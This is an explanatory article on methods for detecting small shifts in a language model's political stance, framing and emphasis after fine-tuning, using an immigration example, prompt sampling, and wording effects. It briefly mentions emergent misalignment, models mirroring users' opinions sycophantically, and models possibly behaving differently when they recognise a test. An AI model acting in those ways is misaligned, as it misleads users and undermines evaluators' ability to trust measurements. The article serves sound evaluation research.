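# Detecting small shifts in a language model's worldview after training

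## What does it mean to say that a model's worldview has shifted?

A language model's worldview has shifted if its replies treat contested subjects differently after further training. The replies may side more often with one party to a dispute, bring up different considerations, or leave some out. Companies often train their models further to make them follow instructions, keep a certain tone or serve one firm's customers, and this can alter replies on subjects that the training data barely mention. The changes often amount to a few percentage points. Such small shifts are hard to detect because rewording a question, or drawing a second batch of replies from the same model, can change the replies by more than that.

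A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

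### Why the same prompt gives different replies

The software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the likeliest one. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours likely tokens. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets it out, is

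$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that only two tokens can follow "Immigration rules should be", and that at temperature 1 "looser" has probability 0.6 and "stricter" has probability 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "looser" almost every time.

A commercial service's replies to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how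 many people are using the service, affects the order of the additions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found almost no effect for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A reply on a contested question may well depend on a token in that middle range, like "looser" above.

So a model has no single answer on immigration. It has a distribution of answers, and a study of shifts compares two such distributions.

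### What further training does

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) describes the two stages that typically follow. In supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning for short, developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. Formally, they minimise $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$.

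Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that an annotator chose and one they rejected. A common method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model towards replies with high predicted reward. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from how it behaved before this training. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

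These procedures can change a model's replies to prompts unlike those in the training data, because the same parameters produce its replies on every topic. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* that even narrow changes that look benign can have unwanted effects on a model's behaviour. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated settings. The baseline model is the model before the training under study, and the trained model is the model after it.

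### Stance, framing and emphasis

From here on, "worldview" means the pattern of stances, framings and emphases in a model's replies across many prompts. The term implies nothing about inner belief.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, use "worldview" more strictly, for stances that stay the same when a question is reworded and are also consistent across policies. They call a preference on a particular policy "political bias". By their standard, the models they tested had no consistent preference on migration, although they favoured both environmental protection and law and order, which come from opposite sides of politics. This definition suits the question of whether a model has an ideology, but is less suited to detecting small shifts. A model that supports looser immigration rules in 40% of its replies, without much consistency, still has a pattern that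 training can alter. A small shift may even appear first on the questions a model answers inconsistently, which a reliability test excludes.

A reply's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral toward a target, such as the proposition that immigration rules should be looser. Stance differs from sentiment. In an example from *Stance Detection* (2023), a writer who is delighted to see Trump leave the White House expresses a positive sentiment but a negative stance toward him.

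Framing is the angle from which a reply presents an issue, such as cost, fairness or security. Emphasis is how much space and prominence a reply gives each consideration, including which ones it omits. Each invented reply below changes one property of the same reference reply.

| Invented reply | What changes |
|---|---|
| "The country should admit more workers. Firms cannot fill their vacancies and newcomers pay taxes, though rents may rise." | Nothing (reference reply) |
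| "The country should not admit more workers. Firms cannot fill their vacancies and newcomers pay taxes, but rents may rise." | Stance |
| "The country should admit more workers. People who do its hardest jobs deserve a legal route and equal rights, though applicants already in the queue may lose out." | Framing: fairness instead of cost |
| "The country should admit more workers. Firms cannot fill their vacancies and newcomers pay taxes." | Emphasis: rents disappear |

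A study that recorded only stance would give the first, third and fourth replies the same label.

The line between framing and emphasis is partly a convention. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a much-used essay in communication research, defines framing in a way that includes emphasis. To frame is to select some aspects of a subject and make them prominent, and what is left out may matter as much as what is included. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and finds several rival ways of analysing frames, from topic-like labels such as "economic" or "morality" to the grammatical roles of killer and victim. Treating emphasis separately is useful in practice because a reply can stay within the economic frame and still lose its one sentence about rents.

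Such differences can affect readers. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, retold by Entman, subjects considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose a programme over a gamble when told it would save 200 people, and 22% chose the same programme when told 400 would die. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) accordingly scores asymmetric coverage, in which a model one-sidedly selects or omits perspectives, separately from whether the model expresses political opinions as its own.

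### The quantity to estimate

To turn a worldview into numbers, a researcher needs a scoring rule: a function $s(x,y)$ that assigns a number to reply $y$ to prompt $x$. It might give 1 to a reply that favours looser immigration rules and 0 to any other, or it might record the share of sentences about cost. The researcher also needs a prompt distribution $D$, the population of prompts, with their weights, to which the result is meant to apply. Write $M_0$ for the baseline model and $M_1$ for the trained model. The shift is

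$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_1(\cdot\mid x)}\,s(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,s(x,y)\Big].$$

A shift can be measured by taking, for each prompt, the average score over all the replies the trained model might give, subtracting the same average for the baseline model, and then averaging these differences over the prompts. Bhatia and colleagues compute essentially this, separately for support, neutral and oppose, and call it drift magnitude. Behavioural shift auditing, the method of Richter and colleagues, compares whole distributions of scores, partly because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

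Suppose, as a running example, that a company fine-tunes an assistant on transcripts of its customer-service conversations. Over the prompt distribution the company cares about, the true share of replies that favour looser immigration rules rises from 40% to 43%, so $\Delta=0.03$, or three percentage points. The true share is the share over all prompts in the distribution and infinitely many replies to each, so nobody can observe it directly.

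The shift belongs to the two models and the prompt distribution together. Suppose that the training raised the share by 8 points on questions about work visas and lowered it by 2 points on questions about asylum:

- with half the questions on each subject, the shift is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = +3 points;
- with 10% on work visas and 90% on asylum, it is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1 point.

The models are the same in both lines, and the sign has flipped.

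Differences between real prompt collections can be large too. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) gave one model two sets of supposedly neutral prompts on the same topics and used the same three judges (language models that label or score replies) for both. On a scale from −2 to +2, replies to information-seeking prompts about climate change averaged −1.63 (towards climate urgency) when the prompts came from a fixed template, and −0.39 when a language model had written them. The model apparently took the template's phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" to presuppose that the problem is severe. On immigration, the averages were 0.00 and −0.02. These are levels in one model, not shifts between two, but if the level can depend this much on the prompts, there is little reason to expect that the shift doesn't.

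### What can imitate or hide three points

A company that measures 40% before the training and 43% after it has to rule out several explanations other than a shift in worldview. The simplest is sampling variation, because a second set of replies from the baseline model would not come out at exactly 40% either. Another is the choice of questions. If the trained model gets more questions about work visas than the baseline model did, the difference between the question sets will look like a shift in the model. Giving both models the same questions prevents this, though an unlucky set can still over-represent subjects on which little changed.

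The wording of a question can itself change the stance a model expresses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared matched prompts that used the politically contested terms of one side or the other (on immigration, "undocumented" and "illegal" would be such a pair). The choice of terms systematically shifted the stance of the replies, and for some models and answer formats it reversed the direction of support. A team that makes small edits to its questions between the two measurements could therefore create a three-point shift without noticing.

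Judges also disagree with each other. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared the company's automated graders with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts, and their even-handedness scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Changing the judge halfway through a study can therefore make it look as if the model's worldview has shifted, and so can a change in the model's style if the judge scores the new style as support for a position.

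The training itself involves chance. The software shuffles the transcripts into a random order set by a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model from the same transcripts. Another run might have ended at 41% or 45%. In that case, the 43% describes one trained model, and part of the three-point difference is due to chance in that run.

The last factor is the serving set-up, meaning the machines and software that produce the replies. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics processors can significantly change a model's replies, especially for models that reason at length before answering. It is less clear how much this affects an average over many replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that differences in benchmark performance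 between models are more likely to come from the models' underlying probabilities, or the length of their replies, than from this kind of noise. Running both models on the same set-up is easy and makes this uncertainty matter less.

Any of these can also work in the opposite direction and bring a real three-point shift down to nothing.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose the company asks the baseline model 1,000 questions and the trained model another 1,000, drawn at random from the same distribution. It collects one reply per question and happens to find exactly 40% and 43%.

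The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. For a share $p$ among $n$ independent replies it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, about 1.5 points for the baseline model and 1.6 for the trained one. The standard error of a difference combines the two:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{1000}+\frac{0.43\times0.57}{1000}}\approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. That is uncomfortably close to the three points at issue.

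A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here it extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −1.3 to +7.3 points, so the data are consistent with both no shift and a shift of seven points.

The p-value, about 0.17 here, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true shift were zero. It does not mean that there is a 17% chance that nothing changed, because that chance also depends on how likely a shift was before seeing the data.

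Researchers commonly report a shift when the p-value falls below 0.05. Under that rule, if they compare two models that do not differ, they will still report a shift 5% of the time, which is a false alarm. The opposite error is a miss, which is failing to detect a real shift. Power is the probability of detecting a real shift of a stated size. If the true shift is three points, the company's design has a power of about 28%, so it would miss the shift in roughly seven studies out of ten. The most likely result would then be "no significant change", which would give the company very little information.

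These figures account only for random variation in which questions and replies were sampled. If the judge misreads the trained model's new style, an estimate from 100,000 replies will be very precise but still wrong.

### Why a small shift can matter, and when it is a fault

A shift of three percentage points would be hard to notice in any one conversation. But if the assistant gives a million replies about immigration, about 30,000 more of them will favour looser rules than before. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) argues that a consistent tendency in a widely used model could plausibly sway its users' opinions and eventually society's, and cites experiments in which texts by language models changed readers' attitudes.

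There are two reasons to worry less. First, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of real traffic showed any sign of political bias, partly because politically slanted questions are rare. Second, Entman cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee its influence on the audience, so showing that a measured shift in replies affects opinion requires separate evidence.

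A shift does not by itself show that something went wrong. Röttger and colleagues note that on some issues, such as racism and domestic violence, nearly everyone wants a model to take a consistent side. Developers also shift their models on purpose. OpenAI, for example, works to make its models more objective and reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors.

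It is disputed whether there is a neutral point for a model to move towards. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that talk of bias presumes an unbiased position that does not exist, and that it is better to ask what position a model's replies take, since people can contest a position. OpenAI does hold its models to a standard of objectivity, though even the reference replies it wrote to illustrate that standard did not score a perfect zero. Measuring a shift does not require settling this dispute, because $\Delta$ compares the trained model with the baseline model rather than with an ideal. Nobody at the company asked for the three-point rise in favour of looser immigration rules, which is a good reason to investigate it but does not make 40% the correct share.

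## Which prompts should the model be given?

Even the sign of a shift can depend on the prompt distribution, so choosing prompts is a sampling problem, like choosing whom to interview for an opinion poll. The terms pollsters use also apply here.

The target population is the set of prompts the result should cover. For the company, that might be every message about immigration that customers will send its assistant next year. Those messages don't exist yet, so the company needs a sampling frame, a list it can draw from, such as last year's messages. If the frame differs from the population, drawing more prompts from it will not remove the resulting error.

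Public chat logs are a popular source of prompts, but some contain a much larger share of political conversations than others. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3.3% of conversations were political in WildChat, a log from a free public chatbot, against 18.7% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users shared by link. Logs also go out of date. Chalkidis searched such logs for prompts on six topics and found only four on the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, since most of that conflict happened after the logs were compiled. There were 150 on immigration, but only nine asked for help with writing. Of the 97 that shared or requested an opinion, 44 leaned towards restriction and 10 towards openness, so a test on a simple random sample of these prompts would partly measure how a model replies to people who want stricter immigration rules.

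Other frames start from politics instead of usage. OpenAI took 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes and wrote five questions on each, two of them emotionally charged. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) includes every motion the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments voted on in a given period. This means the researchers don't choose the questions, but it misses issues the parliaments did not vote on.

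A researcher can divide the sampling frame into groups called strata, such as work visas and asylum, before drawing prompts. Drawing a set number of prompts from each stratum guarantees that rare subjects appear. The researcher then weights each stratum by its share of the target population.

A fixed list of questions has no such link to a population. Asking a model the same 62 questions a thousand times each would measure its replies to those 62 precisely but reveal nothing about its reply to a sixty-third. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which tests 17 models for authoritarian tendencies, calculates confidence intervals in two ways. For items from psychological questionnaires, the intervals cover only the variation between repeated replies, on the grounds that the items already span the concept. For realistic prompts, the intervals come from recomputing the result on many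 random redraws of the prompts. A company that wants to draw conclusions about a model's views on immigration in general, and not just about its replies to a particular list, needs the second kind of interval.

### Closed questions and open requests

A closed question offers a set of answers, such as "agree" and "disagree", while an open request leaves the form of the reply to the model. Closed questions are easy to run and score, because each answer takes a few tokens and nobody has to judge its stance. Early studies relied on them heavily, often using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions with four possible answers each and no neutral option.

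The best-known evidence against this practice is dated because it concerns GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave both models each proposition in ten multiple-choice wordings and in ten open tasks, such as writing a blog post, and told them to take a side in both formats. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing in multiple choice to mostly agreeing in free text on any proposition, which suggests that a habit of picking "agree" explains part of the gap.

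Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They ranked ten values, such as power and hedonism, by how strongly each of eight models expressed them. Two questionnaires produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. They also ranked the values by the probabilities each model gave to prewritten replies to real people's queries, and these rankings correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3. One explanation they offer is that questionnaire items openly name the trait they measure, which makes the socially approved answer easy to produce.

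Across 14 models, Einwiller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 (95% interval −0.47 to 0.61) between authoritarian answers to closed questions and authoritarian replies to realistic prompts. When the models answered the same questionnaire items in free text, the correlation with those replies was 0.65 (0.02 to 0.91). The intervals are very wide because there were so few models, so closed questions may still have some predictive value.

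*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test because it is affordable for millions of replies and its results point in the same direction as those of other instruments. The argument about cost is sound, but the one about consistency is weaker, because the questionnaires that Song and colleagues used also agreed with each other but were a poor match for replies to real queries.

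Closed questions can help detect shifts if changes in the answers track changes in open replies, which could happen even if the levels disagree. The limited evidence suggests they may not. Einwiller and colleagues tested four versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of its training. The later versions gave more authoritarian answers to closed questions than the first, while their replies to realistic prompts became, if anything, less authoritarian. Although this is a single model, the result is reason enough to use closed questions only as a quick check for possible shifts and to base the estimate on open requests.

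A model's answers can also depend on the kind of open request. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics and found that they mirrored the user's opinion two to three times as often in a debate as when the user asked for their view. A set of only single questions therefore won't show how the model responds to customers who argue.

### IssueBench: prompts from real requests

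Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* to test models on open requests that resemble what people really type. It covers one kind of use, help with writing, and they built it in five steps:

1. They collected 1.77 million first messages from five datasets of conversations with language models. They kept the English ones and removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as coding requests, which left about 408,000.
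2. GPT-4, whose accuracy they had checked on 1,000 hand-labelled messages, picked out 32,100 that related to political issues.
3. Software grouped similar messages into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded spam, very toxic material and other unsuitable clusters, and took one issue from each of the remaining 212. They phrased every issue in three ways: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad").
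4. GPT-4 found 8,700 requests for writing help among the political messages. Four annotators replaced the issue in each with a blank and deleted any slant, but kept the spelling mistakes. This gave 3,916 different templates, including "write me a poeem about …".
5. Combining every issue, framing and template gave 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

A judge model scores stance by putting each reply into one of six classes: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its replies fall into the same class. The eight models they tested, all from 2024, had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the neutrally phrased issues. This threshold is poorly suited to detecting small shifts, because a rise from 40% to 43% would not register, while a rise from 49% to 51% would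 look like a new tendency. A before-and-after study should instead compare the share of replies in each class.

The design also gives every issue the same weight, although the clusters ranged from 15 to 540 messages. Because it pairs every issue with every template, it includes requests that few people would make, such as one for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the regulation of cryptocurrency.

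Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) have since adapted *IssueBench* for newer models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 77 of its templates with 107 propositions, most of them from voter guides for the 2026 Swedish election, and tested six models. With neutral phrasing, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions, while xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposition. This may well be due to the phrasing, since one example of a "neutral" prompt requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already one-sided. The researchers picked the templates by hand and don't claim that they reflect how often voters request each kind of text. They also hadn't finished checking the judge's labels against human ones.

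### Templates or prompts written by a model

Chalkidis tested whether templates distort the result. The study covered six topics, three tasks (writing help, information and opinions) and three user stances (neutral and one for each side). Each combination had 50 templated prompts and 50 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions, with real prompts as examples.

Three people then ranked sets of three prompts, one real, one templated and one written by Claude, by how likely a person was to have typed them. The real and Claude-written prompts had almost the same mean rank, 1.25 and 1.26, while the templated ones were judged less likely, at 1.53. Three language models distinguished the templated prompts from the others even more clearly. A model that can recognise a test might reply differently during it, but Chalkidis did not check whether this happened.

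The templates also gave more one-sided estimates of stance, and not only on climate change. Across all neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's replies were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint of the scale with templates and 0.07 with Claude's prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of this difference. On immigration, the methods differed mainly in writing tasks, where templates gave −0.46 (towards openness) and Claude's prompts gave 0.00. With one-sided prompts, the methods differed by about as much, but in no consistent direction.

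If a template pushes the baseline and trained models' scores equally, it doesn't affect the measured shift, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the push. It does not cancel if the replies are already at the end of the scale. When the user took the side of climate urgency and asked for writing help, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.98 with both kinds of prompts, which leaves almost no room for further movement in that direction. These one-sided requests mostly measure whether the model does what the user says. Training can change that too, so they are worth including, but the company should analyse them separately from the neutral ones.

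When a model writes the prompts, responsibility for them shifts to whoever instructs it. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 2,000 questions about contested issues in the United States. The instructions favoured the form "What do you think about X?" and encouraged politically loaded language. These questions suit a study of requests for opinions, but they don't represent customers who want help with a letter to the immigration office. The model's own tendencies also affect the prompts. In Chalkidis's early trials, Claude wrote mostly US-centred prompts, and some of its later ones didn't make clear which war they were about.

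Using real messages as examples and having a person check the results reduce these problems. Chalkidis used a single model to write the prompts and suggests trying a second. If the estimated shift disappears when another model writes the prompts, it probably reflects the prompts more than the training. Neither the baseline nor the trained model should write the prompts, because its slant could bias them.

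### Equal weights and usage weights

Once the company has a shift for each topic, it must combine them:

$$\Delta=\sum_h w_h\,\Delta_h,$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the shift on topic $h$, $w_h$ is the weight of that topic, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that the company divides immigration into four topics and looks up how often customers raise each.

| Topic | Shift (points) | Equal weight | Contribution | Usage weight | Contribution |
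|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work visas | +8 | 25% | +2.0 | 55% | +4.4 |
| Asylum | −2 | 25% | −0.5 | 25% | −0.5 |
| Citizenship tests | −4 | 25% | −1.0 | 15% | −0.6 |
| Border enforcement | −6 | 25% | −1.5 | 5% | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | 100% | **−1.0** | 100% | **+3.0** |

The usage-weighted figure measures the change across the conversations customers have. The equally weighted figure is the average change across a list of topics, so it depends on how somebody drew up the list. If the company split work visas into seasonal and skilled work, with a shift of +8 on each, the equally weighted average over five topics would be +0.8 instead of −1.0.

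The weighting does not always matter this much. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge, and found that the models' scores changed but their ranking did not. This is unsurprising if a model that is better at one subject tends to be better at most others. A shift in stance on one topic does not tend to come with similar shifts on others, so the weighting can matter more.

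Pooling whatever prompts are at hand is the worst choice. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of labelling grievances in text, points out that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of strata "estimates no well-defined quantity". Weighting topics by usage is the natural choice for the company, which is concerned with what customers read. It should still publish the shift on each topic so that readers with other concerns can apply their own weights.

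### Fixing prompts in advance and holding some back

The company should settle the prompts, their weights and the rules for exclusion before anyone sees a reply from the trained model. Otherwise, even someone acting in good faith can easily pick out the topics on which the model seems to have changed. If the company tests 20 topics separately at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

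Choosing prompts by the *baseline* model's replies can also give misleading results. Suppose the company asks the baseline model every question once and, to leave room for a rise, keeps only the questions on which the reply did not favour looser rules. The baseline score on those questions is zero by construction. If the company asked the same model again, some replies would favour looser rules, so the model would appear to have shifted even though it had not changed. The company can avoid this by selecting questions with one batch of replies and measuring the baseline with a new batch.

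Some of the prompts should stay hidden from the people who train the model. If they see a shift on known questions, they may train it away on those questions and leave it in place elsewhere. Einwiller and colleagues raise a similar worry about published questionnaires, which may have entered models' training data by accident. Hidden prompts also allow a fair second test. If the open set suggests that the shift is confined to work visas, the company can check this on questions it didn't use to form that idea. It should hold back whole questions, because rewording a known question doesn't make it new.

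Finally, subjects far from the training data need their own stratum. The transcripts in the running example are mostly about topics like refunds and deliveries, and a team that wrote its prompts to resemble them would never ask about immigration. Random sampling from ordinary traffic would hardly help, because at WildChat's rate, 1,000 conversations would include about 33 political ones, and only some of those would concern immigration.

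*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) used queries with this kind of spread, 100 each on public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. The company could likewise search the transcripts to confirm how often refunds, consumer law and immigration come up, then set a quota of prompts for each. It should report the immigration result separately, because a three-point shift on a subject that makes up 1% of conversations would add only 0.03 points to an average weighted by all of the assistant's traffic.

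## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

The company can ask the same question in many ways, such as asking whether immigration rules should be looser or less strict, listing the answers in either order, or labeling them with letters or numbers. Language models often change their answers in response to these differences, even though a person with a settled opinion would not. The changes can easily exceed the three-point shift the company is looking for. This makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable if the wording affects the baseline and trained models differently.

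### Seven ways to change a prompt

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their six datasets have correct answers (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, a test of cultural knowledge). The other three contain questions about opinions or values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). They set the temperature to zero so that changes in the answers would come from the prompts and not from random sampling.

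For each question, model and kind of change, they computed a consistency ratio:

$$C_i=\frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of variants of question $i$ that got a valid answer, and $n_i(y)$ is the number that got answer $y$. If a model answers "agree" to seven variants out of ten and "disagree" to three, the ratio is 0.7.

| Kind of change | What changes | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
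|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | Answers reversed, rotated or swapped | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | Separators, spacing, capitals, layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | Numbers or symbols instead of A, B, C, D | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | Instruction in different words | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling | Small mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logical equivalence | Instruction with the same logical meaning | 0.943 | 0.928 |
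| Synonyms | Near-synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| **Mean** | | **0.849** | **0.787** |

Models answered opinion questions less consistently than questions with a correct answer under every kind of change, although the gap almost disappeared with synonyms. Excluding changes to option order, mean consistency would be 0.863 for opinion questions and 0.910 for the others. Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a correct answer keeps a model's response stable, whereas on an opinion question the model may treat the wording or the position of an option as a cue.

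They tested these differences with a generalised estimating equation, a kind of regression that allows for the similarity between answers to variants of the same question. The outcome was whether the answer to a variant matched the model's most common answer to that question. The interaction between question type and kind of change had a χ² statistic of 175, where chance would give about 6, so the extra instability of answers to opinion questions clearly depends on the kind of change. The kinds of change also affected the four models differently (χ² of 617, where chance would give about 18). A model whose answers stay stable when questions are paraphrased may therefore still be sensitive to the order of the options.

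The figures for option order may partly understate how stable the models' opinions were. With four options the ratio cannot fall below 0.25, so 0.328 would mean that the models had almost no stable opinions. The paper explains how a substituted label such as "1" was matched to the original "A", but not whether reordered opinion options were matched by content. If answers were compared by letter, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from A to D.

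Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did compare the content of the chosen options. They gave three instruction-tuned models the same survey questions in five templates. On average, answers under the template with reversed options differed from those under the other templates on 47% to 51% of questions. The same average was 28% to 45% for each of the other four templates. Option order therefore strongly affects individual answers, even if 0.328 is an overestimate.

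It is hard to predict whether a model will favour the first or last option. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, but GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 points when restating its view openly and the last by 23.3 points in a yes/no format.

Repeating a question in the same wording does not show how much the wording affects the answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked models factual and mathematical questions five times each, using either one wording or five. The share of questions that a model got right every time was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower with five wordings.

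### When the effect of wording cancels

A low consistency ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a measured shift is wrong. Let $p_{mv}$ be the share of replies that favour looser rules when model $m$ gets variant $v$, with $m=0$ for the baseline model and $m=1$ for the trained model. A simple model of this share is

$$p_{mv}=\mu+\Delta m+w_v+c_v m.$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline model's average share over all variants, and $\Delta$ is the average shift. $w_v$ is the effect of variant $v$ on the baseline model, and $c_v$ is its extra effect on the trained model. Both $w_v$ and $c_v$ average zero over the variants. The formula is an approximation because a share near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

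If both models get variant $v$, the measured shift is

$$p_{1v}-p_{0v}=\Delta+c_v.$$

The wording effect $w_v$ no longer appears. If training hasn't changed the model's sensitivity to wording, $c_v$ is zero and any single variant gives the right shift on average.

If the baseline model gets variant $a$ and the trained model gets variant $b$, the result is $\Delta+(w_b-w_a)+c_b$, which still includes the difference between the wordings. When every question shares the new wording, as with a rewritten instruction, asking more questions won't shrink this error. When each question gets a randomly chosen variant for each model, the error averages out over many questions, but the extra noise makes a small shift harder to see.

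Changing the wording of a question can change the answer substantially. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate tweets from 1 to 5, then asked again with new wording and an inverted scale. After conversion back to the original scale, the two ratings of a tweet differed by 1.05 points on average. Averaging over many tweets would cancel some of these differences, but not necessarily all.

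The remaining term, $c_v$, is an interaction between wording and training. Giving both models the same variant doesn't remove it.

### How one template can give the wrong sign

Suppose the company asks a question with two options, "looser" and "stricter". The training raises the model's support for looser rules by 3 points but also makes it more likely to pick whichever option comes first.

| Share choosing "looser" | "Looser" first | "Looser" last | Average |
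|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 46% | 34% | 40% |
| Trained model | 57% | 29% | 43% |
| Shift (points) | +11 | −5 | +3 |

In the formula, $\Delta$ is 3, $w_v$ is +6 or −6, and $c_v$ is +8 or −8. A company that always listed "looser" last would conclude that its assistant had become *less* favourable to looser rules. Asking more questions with the options in that order would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

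Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal in models they had trained on survey questions. Each question came with the majority answer of one of two demographic groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, and they varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. They then measured how closely the models' answers matched each group's. When they tested the models with the training template, a larger share of one group's answers moved the model towards that group. When they reversed the options but kept the numbers beside them in ascending order, the same training usually appeared to move the model away from that group.

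The models appear to have partly learned to prefer certain numbers. On the religion questions, for example, one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a model could match that group fairly often by choosing high numbers. Reversing the options puts the other group's answers beside those numbers. Two templates that changed only the instruction gave results similar to the original. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the measured effect, by a lot for some training methods.

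This is an extreme case, because the training and the test used the same numbered layout. Customer-service transcripts contain no survey questions, so the company has less reason to expect a full reversal. But the measured effect of other kinds of training can also depend on wording. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, half of them political, and gave the models the test in ten wordings. On both the economic and the social scale, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording for Gemma and Mistral, but not clearly for Llama 3 or Falcon.

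Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, studied versions of a small model, Phi-3, fine-tuned on Reddit posts by different groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the version trained on women's posts averaged 0.08 higher than the version trained on liberals' posts. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options and converted the answers back to the original scale, it averaged 0.06 lower. They attribute the effect of option order to the underlying model, not the fine-tuning. But the effect ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 across the fine-tuned versions, and only from 0.17 to 0.23 when they prompted the original model to play the same groups. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the size of the effect, even if it didn't create it.

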